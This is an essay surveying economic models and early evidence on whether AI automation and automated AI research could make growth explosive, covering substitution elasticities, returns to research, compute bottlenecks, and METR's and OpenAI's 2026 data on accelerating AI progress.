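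Jones and Tonetti also consider what would happen if machines could never do 5 per cent of tasks. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Unlimited machine work on the other 95 per cent would multiply output by about 3.6 if σ is 0.3, or by 20 if σ is 0.5. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people improved at the tasks they still did.

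The forecasts have changed a lot between versions. Earlier in March 2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quoted a draft in which output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become visible some time after 2100. Peter McCluskey of the blog Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones present the work, cites a fastest scenario with growth of 13 per cent by 2040 and a σ of 0.2. These changes show how sensitive the results are to assumptions that the historical data don't settle.

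### How quickly machines will take over the slow tasks

McCluskey expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. He accepts most of the model but thinks its pace of automation is far too slow. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. McCluskey expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, and he thinks σ will then matter little because human labour will no longer be the weak link. He still expects other limits, such as energy.

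His forecast for robots is the weakest part of his case. He bases it on how quickly AI has improved at software and other computer work, and assumes that physical skills will follow the same pattern. But if he is right about robots, Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce much faster growth, so their disagreement with him is mostly about engineering.

Coey objects to the structure of the model. Every new idea improves machines across all tasks, whereas companies would direct research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it can't show what happens when AI improves itself. Tom Davidson and colleagues have built a model that does separate them. Finally, people and machines in the model never work on the same task together. If AI made electricians and nurses faster instead of replacing them, the slow tasks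 would speed up before machines could do them alone.

Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them. Clancy's reply to Besiroglu also applies to the point about directing research at bottlenecks. Companies have always had a strong incentive to replace expensive labour, and they now spend much more on research than a century ago, yet growth has not risen. Besiroglu answers that engineers used to automate one small piece of work at a time, often after costly changes to everything around it, whereas an AI that could do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once, and its owners could run more copies of it by buying more chips.

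### Besiroglu's case against Clancy

Besiroglu and Clancy debated what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65 per cent chance, and Clancy 10 to 20 per cent.

Besiroglu argues that a few remaining human tasks would not prevent an explosion. Even if machines could do only 75 per cent of tasks, he expects output to rise tenfold or a hundredfold, because people would concentrate on the other 25 per cent. The formula that lets workers move between tasks supports him only if σ is high enough. Output rises sevenfold at a σ of 0.3 and sixteenfold at 0.5, and a hundredfold rise requires a σ of about 0.7.

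Whether such a rise counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A sixteenfold rise over ten years means average growth of 32 per cent a year. Over twenty years it means 15 per cent, and over a century only 2.8 per cent, not far from normal. Besiroglu expects machines to take over most work within a few decades, because the computing power used to train AI had doubled about every six months over the previous ten years. Clancy notes that this increase had not yet sped up economic growth.

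Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Robots may lag behind software, rare materials may run short, and many jobs leave no written record for a machine to learn from. Crops take time to grow and diseases to progress. Some work, such as competing advertising campaigns, mostly cancels itself out. Laws and habits would delay the use of new ideas. If machines did make some industries explosively productive, those industries' products would become so cheap that they would soon make up little of GDP.

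Besiroglu replies that money and intelligence can replace much of the waiting. Suppose an engineer wants to know the pressure at which a valve fails, to within one of 1,024 steps, and each test takes a month. If she tests one valve at a time and halves the range each month, she needs ten tests and ten months. If she instead tests 31 valves at once, then another 31 within the range that remains, she finishes in two months with 62 tests. To finish in one month, she would need 1,023 tests. She can therefore save time by paying for more tests, at a rising price per month saved, but she can't finish in less than a month.

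Simulations could remove even that month if engineers understood valves well enough to trust the results. This is more realistic for cars, rockets and chips than for the human body, because their physics is well understood. Besiroglu thinks AI could also reduce the need for some drug trials by making better use of earlier results and predicting which molecules are toxic. Researchers would still have to check those predictions against real patients before relying on them.

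Clancy considers these replies speculative and doubts that all of them will work. If ten independent obstacles each had a 90 per cent chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all ten would be about 35 per cent. But the obstacles are not independent, since the same AI would be working on all of them, and success with robots would help in laboratories, mines and factories. Growth could also become explosive with some obstacles remaining, as long as they affected only a small part of the economy or people could find substitutes for what was scarce.

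## When automated research would make growth accelerate

AI could speed up research in two ways. First, companies could keep buying chips and improving their software, as they do now, so that the number of AI researchers grew much faster than the number of human researchers ever has. Technology would then advance quickly for as long as companies could keep this up. Second, AI researchers could find ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips, and the additional researchers could find further ways. Growth would then accelerate even if companies stopped adding chips and improving the software themselves, unless ideas got harder to find too quickly.

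### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI research effort will probably grow fast enough to produce a century's worth of new technology in under ten years. They measure this effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. In early 2025, they estimated that the supply of chips for running AI systems was multiplying by 2.5 each year, and that the cost of running a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by 25 each year.

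MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it divides the yearly percentage increases, 2,400 per cent (25-fold growth) and 4 per cent. At these rates, AI research effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years, a ratio of about 80. The 25-fold figure may also be too high. One argument in their footnotes implies that running costs fall only about threefold when training becomes ten times as effective, which would reduce the growth of AI research effort to about eightfold a year.

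Their forecast can hold even with both corrections. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort equals all human research effort at the start of the decade and then grows only fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, they calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress at the normal rate. They estimate that a century's worth would require about a 600-fold increase in research effort.

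Solving the idea production function directly gives slightly less optimistic numbers. If research input grows smoothly, it must rise about 2,600-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, to produce a century of progress in a decade. The figure of 600 is lower partly because it assumes that much of the extra effort arrives on the first day. Fivefold growth a year would produce about 280 years of progress in a decade. The value of β doesn't affect these results if it is chosen to fit past growth, because a higher β slows normal progress by the same proportion.

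The weaker step is from AI research effort to research input. If thinking makes up half the cost of research and σ is 0.5, even unlimited thinking only doubles research input, far short of 2,600-fold. Laboratories and instruments would have to increase too, or AI would have to find ways to do without them.

Much like Besiroglu, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to get round this with simulations and better use of data. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. A world with the mathematics of 2125 and the medicine of 2025 might count as a hundred years ahead on average, but people would still die of today's diseases.

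They also discuss a less favourable equation, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which technological growth depends on the logarithm of research input. Every tenfold increase in research then adds the same amount to the growth rate. In their example, a ten-million-fold increase raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, more than ten times the old rate. Growth reaches that level only at the end of the decade and averages about 10.6 per cent, so the decade brings some 70 years of progress at the old rate. This assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. If they do, with a β of 2.4, the decade brings about 35 years of progress.

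Both equations can fit the data from the twentieth century, when American research effort rose roughly twentyfold. Their predictions differ by a factor of four or more for a ten-million-fold increase, and no one has observed an increase close to that size.

### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

In the feedback route, research input depends on technology. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on it. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, then S = c · A, where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting this into the idea production function gives:

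growth of A = δ · (c · A)^λ · A^(−β) = constant · A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r, the ratio λ/β, is above one. Each doubling of cumulative research then more than doubles the quality of the software, and so provides more than enough researchers for the next doubling. If r is below one, each round of improvement provides too few. With λ at 1, the results are:

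| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 87% | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 10 years |
| 3 | 0.33 | 400% | about 350,000 years |

With a β of 0.8, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years, so it must stop applying before then. The feedback loop weakens almost immediately if β is 3, which is roughly its value for the American economy.

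Feedback alone is therefore not enough to make growth accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those designing the next copier at Xerox, but the effect on photocopiers was negligible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions a stronger loop, in which better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. This loop has run for decades without an explosion, and people did much of the work throughout.

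A in this equation measures how efficiently AI can do research, not how intelligent the AI is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the result an "efficiency explosion". He considers it something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose whichever helped more.

### Estimates of r for software and chips

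Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it. If a program becomes 28 per cent more efficient every year while the number of people working on it grows by 20 per cent, r is about 1.4.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, collected several such estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds others, including one for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The table combines the two collections:

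| Technology | Central estimate of r | Range, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | |
| Chip technology | about 4 | |

Some of the software figures are above one and some are below. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 per cent chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress.

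Their figure for chips is higher but depends more on judgement. They start from an r of about 5, which matches the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for chip density. They lower this to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research. They then double it because more computing power also trains more capable AI, and reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They give chip technology a 65 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, and software and chip technology together a 75 per cent chance. They would raise that to 90 per cent if robots could also build the chip factories. They call the work a rough research note, and all of these figures ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

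A serious problem with the software estimates is that AI companies gained computing power and staff at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year after 2010. If larger experiments produced half of the improvement in software and researchers produced the other half, an estimated r of 1.2 would be 0.6 with computing power held fixed. A review cited by Davidson and colleagues tries to correct for this and estimates that r is between 0.5 and 2.

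Measuring only efficiency can also make estimates of r too low, because it leaves out new abilities. The estimates come from periods of fairly steady growth, but growth would not be steady during an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside steady growth as one of the remaining tasks.

### How linked sectors lower the threshold

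Software doesn't have to sustain the loop alone, because better chips run more AI researchers and a richer economy can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these links in a model where research in one sector raises productivity in others.

Simple arithmetic shows how the links add up. Suppose AI does the same share f of the tasks in every sector, and that σ is 1, so plenty of AI labour can make up for a shortage of human labour. If the amount of AI labour rises by 1 per cent, research input in every field rises by f per cent. Let r be 5 for chips, 1.2 for software and a third for all other technology, and let workers earn two thirds of income. The extra research and production then lead to further AI labour:

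| Link | Further rise in AI labour |
|---|---|
| Better chips | 5f per cent |
| Better software | 1.2f per cent |
| A larger economy that buys more chips | 1.5f per cent |
| Total | 7.7f per cent |

The economy grows by 1.5f per cent because better general technology adds f/3, AI labour in production adds another 2f/3, and part of the extra output goes into more machines, which raise output again. If f is above 13 per cent, 7.7f is more than 1, so every increase in AI labour causes a larger one and growth accelerates. Without the links through chips and software, growth would accelerate only if f exceeded 67 per cent.

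The full model is more complex but gives the same threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in a column about the model, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. Automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in producing ordinary goods, because chip research has had such high returns.

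In the most dramatic simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The 5 per cent can determine whether growth accelerates. If r for software were only 0.8, the software loop would fade by itself, but in the simplified arithmetic, the links through chips and the wider economy would raise the total to about 1.1, enough for acceleration. Even then, they note that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to explode.

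### Where Davidson and colleagues part from Jones and Tonetti

The 13 per cent threshold depends on σ being 1. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the remaining human tasks are weak links, and AI's share of the cost of research shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI does tasks that make up 20 per cent of the cost of research, comfortably above the 13 per cent threshold. If the amount of AI labour doubles and nothing else changes, its share of the cost falls to about 11 per cent, which is below the threshold. For growth to keep accelerating, AI's share would therefore have to stay above 13 per cent even as AI labour increased.

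Davidson and colleagues agree that such weak links matter. They show that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the fall in its share. Their six-year simulation leaves out the weak links, so it can't show whether automation would be fast enough in practice.

The two models differ in how they treat research as well as in σ. Davidson and colleagues separate software, chips and the rest of the economy, so the fields with the highest returns can drive the feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas, which doesn't allow this. But in both models, how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks can decide the outcome.

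### Cheaper AI labour and abler AI

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, tried to measure whether automation is fast enough within AI research. He objects that the usual equation treats any researcher as equal to some number of weaker ones. It implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

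He therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work a chip can do on tasks AI can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do at all. His model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without working any faster. An explosion requires both to improve quickly.

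Each has its own version of r, which must be above one for growth to accelerate. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that each year the same chips can do about 2.5 times as much work, while research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

For capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. With a σ of 0.61, the r for capability is 3.45.

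That result hardly depends on the disputed value of σ. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the same inputs give an r of about 1.9, and with no substitution at all they give 1.35. AI would remove weak links too quickly for them to stop the loop. Better software alone would automate nearly 70 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with about 2 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's history of American business.

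This pace is hard to believe. If growth in computing power is included, after three years researchers would be spending all their time on less than a thousandth of what their job once involved. The choice of tasks is the most likely reason the estimate is so fast. METR selected tasks that it could set and score, so their lengths may be a poor guide to how researchers divide their time between short and long tasks. Deciding what to study or persuading colleagues to drop a failing project would be difficult to turn into a test.

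Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the cases, and only the one for capability held in 37 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The results do show that researchers most need to measure the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

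### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage of chips for testing could stop the loop even if both of his conditions held.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power. In its main model the two are strong substitutes, so adding many AI researchers could speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips. In its alternative model the elasticity of substitution, σ, is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

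The two models differ in what counts as an experiment. Suppose a company acquires ten times as many chips while its largest AI systems also become ten times as big. It can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more full-scale ones. The alternative model accounts for full-scale experiments needing more computing as systems grow. Which model is right therefore depends on how often researchers can trust small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

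Able researchers need fewer experiments, and efficient software reduces the computing power each one needs. But some improvements work in small models and disappear in large ones, and researchers can't be certain in advance which ones will, just by thinking. Whitfill and Wu admit that their data on wages and research computing are limited, and they plan controlled trials to measure σ more directly.

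If σ were zero, progress would depend on how fast companies could build and power more chips, and the software loop would not accelerate by itself. Progress could still be fast, because the world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022.

### Steps that take time

In the example with a β of 0.8, the first doubling takes a year and the twenty-first takes about three weeks. At some point the equation requires new generations of AI faster than anyone could train and test them.

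Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time" and shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless this time quickly shrinks towards zero. If every generation took at least a month, AI could still improve enormously, and even faster than exponentially, but the curve would never become vertical. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit once research is very fast. It adds that if companies' improvements spread to one another, the industry could sustain a loop that no single company could sustain alone.

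More researchers can shorten a generation only if they can divide the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In the usual equation, by contrast, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress.

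Trammell proposes that progress also depends on methods that let many researchers work at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these methods improve as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above one would therefore no longer guarantee an explosion, though an r below one would still rule it out.

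He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This experiment could separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of the problem, two effects that are mixed together in historical data.

### Galor's hidden threshold

In *The Third Great Transition*, the economist Oded Galor (2026) argues that steady growth can hide the approach of a sudden change comparable to the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. On his view, AI could be close to starting such a loop even if productivity growth has not risen yet.

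In his theory, AI must keep improving just to keep up with the technological frontier, and its advances bring diminishing returns relative to that frontier. AI capability and technology therefore grow at the same rate, and productivity growth can stay constant. But the absolute level of AI capability keeps rising, and eventually it crosses a threshold beyond which AI can innovate without people. Recursive improvement then begins, and growth either settles at a much higher rate or accelerates forever.

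This is a useful warning against treating steady growth as proof that AI will never matter much. But we would also expect steady growth if AI were not very important for productivity, so it isn't evidence for Galor's theory. Without an independent measure of the threshold, a supporter could explain every year of steady growth by saying that AI had not reached the threshold yet.

The clearest evidence against the theory would be if AI ran whole research programmes without people for years, across most of science and engineering, and technology advanced no faster than before. Economists would have to agree in advance on what counts as autonomous innovation, or the theory's defenders could always move the threshold. Galor also expects AI capability to keep rising until it crosses that threshold, so it would count against him if capability levelled off while people were still essential to research.

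A gradual acceleration would count against a sudden transition, but not against faster growth. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth doubles when AI does 8 per cent of tasks, long before it can work alone. There may also be no single threshold if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that AI will be superhuman at some things and poor at others. AI could begin to innovate independently in mathematics years before it does in medicine, and growth would then rise a little with each field.

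## What AI has done to the pace of research so far

AI improved enough in 2025 and 2026 to offer a first test of the claim that intelligence limits innovation. If intelligence is the main limit in nearly every field, cheap machine intelligence should speed up most of them, including laboratory science, because better planning would reduce the number of experiments needed. If slow physical steps are the main limit, mathematics and software should speed up a great deal and laboratory science only a little, with untested ideas piling up. If extra intelligence adds little anywhere, even mathematicians should gain only some help with routine work.

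Hardly anyone has measured the pace of research across a whole field. Most of the evidence comes from individual achievements, test scores and scientists' own estimates, so comparing fields is easier than saying how much any of them has sped up.

### Mathematics and theoretical physics

AI faces the fewest obstacles in mathematics, because mathematicians need no laboratory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a well-known estimate. Below a trillion, for example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than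 the square root of the given number, which for a trillion is a million.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

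Over 167 years, many of the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is strong evidence that more reasoning can solve problems that have long defeated talented people, and it is unlikely that someone else was about to find it. But according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

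A few famous proofs are also weak evidence about the speed of mathematics as a whole. AI companies choose which problems to work on, have little reason to announce their failures, and can use far more computing power on a famous problem than on an ordinary one.

Some mathematicians think the companies are chasing the wrong goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding and that the race to solve famous ones as a benchmark harms mathematics. The Riemann proof, which came two months later, fits their complaint unusually well. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable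 travesty of slop".

The complaint matters for innovation if it means that the proof contains little that anyone can reuse. The theorem itself is certainly reusable, since the many results that mathematicians proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. But hard problems have often been valuable mainly for the methods people invented while working on them. Attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, helped nineteenth-century mathematicians develop modern algebra. People can't learn methods from a proof they can't read, although another machine might. The medallists' objection is therefore stronger if people remain essential to research than if machines take over most of it.

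Theoretical physicists also work mostly with pen, paper and computers. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. It got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

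At that price, calculation is no longer scarce. But every problem in the test was well defined, and someone had already decided it was worth solving. If a physicist spends a third of her time on such calculations, doing them instantly would let her finish 50 per cent more work. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of each calculation.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

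AI researchers need computing power to try out their ideas but not laboratory equipment, so their field lies between mathematics and laboratory science. Early measurements of AI's effect on programming were discouraging. METR ran a randomised trial, described in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

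Those developers used models from early 2025. Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest a speed-up, but by then such trials had become harder to run, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The older result still gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

In 2026 METR tried to measure progress at a leading company from the inside. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main results:

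| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast have scores risen since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does this change with other methods of analysis? | From 1.1 to 2.9 |
| What is the figure if models from all developers count? | 1.4 |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80 per cent |

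The central estimate means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. METR is less certain than the confidence interval implies, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Even so, the estimate was higher than some well-informed people had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

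Outsiders can't check the most important parts of the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. That analysis might have been the best available evidence on whether anything other than intelligence holds AI research back.

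### AI researchers or more chips?

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the acceleration accounts for half of current progress. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it accounts for about 40 per cent of current progress, and the rest comes mostly from the chips and human ideas that drove progress before. METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

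Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose that growing training compute and better software each produced half of Anthropic's earlier progress. For progress to double while compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, and the two can replace each other fairly easily (a σ of 1), the pace of software improvement grows with the square root of the work, so tripling it with the same experiments takes nine times as much work.

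The same calculation, applied to METR's range and with AI causing the whole acceleration, gives very different answers:

| Overall progress | Software progress | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 times as fast | 7.8 times as much |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as much |

Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten times, because software also gets harder to improve as the easiest ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. This agreement supports her estimate only weakly, since the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them. Counting code wouldn't settle the question either. Someone who replied to a July 2026 post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa describes testing many more product ideas in code, at lower cost, but finding good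 ones about as often as before.

METR's central estimate, if right, is also evidence about how serious weak links are. With a σ of 0.5 and thinking making up half the cost of research, unlimited thinking could at most double the pace of software progress. Yet the central estimate implies that the pace rose 2.8-fold, or about 2.4-fold if AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Researchers may therefore be able to replace experiments with thought more easily than a σ of 0.5 allows. Alternatively, AI may have made each experiment cheaper, or Anthropic may have given researchers more chips for experiments. The low end of METR's range, a 1.6-fold rise, is possible even with a σ of 0.5.

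The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI systems doing research caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, he points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models. These learn through trial and error (reinforcement learning) to work through a problem before they answer. AI was then too weak to do much research, so nobody credited it with that speed-up. Anthropic's models show no acceleration in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later.

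Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the first half of this argument. It shows the industry's best scores rising 90 per cent faster from April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with Anthropic having done some catching up, though METR suggests other reasons for the gap, such as Anthropic tuning its models less closely to benchmarks. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It thinks AI is the main reason progress has stayed fast since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

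Future data could show which account is right. If the cause was a one-off change in training methods, Anthropic's pace should rise to a new level and stay there. If the cause is automated researchers, the pace should keep rising as they improve, and other companies that use them heavily should see a second acceleration of their own.

### A sharp break in OpenAI's data

OpenAI may already have seen one. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.8 means about 45 per cent.

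In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyze data on 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

The contrast is sharp partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

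gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a simple explanation that needs no AI researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a large amount of unused computing power all at once. On this account the rapid fall should end when OpenAI has used up its backlog. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition together.

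Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's loss curve.

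Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but broader indices of capability did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Whatever the cause, loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast at useful work.

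Better data may matter as much as better ideas about algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of each year's public training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the text cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and improvements in the models cut it by a factor of 3.7. AI can help select and clean text, so more machine intelligence may speed up some of this progress, but it will do less for progress that depends on text nobody has yet written or collected.

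### Desk work that needs judgement

Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear criteria for success. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models less clearly defined tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

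Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the marks and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, even though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in a real research job, so a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores may overstate how much faster models are improving at such work.

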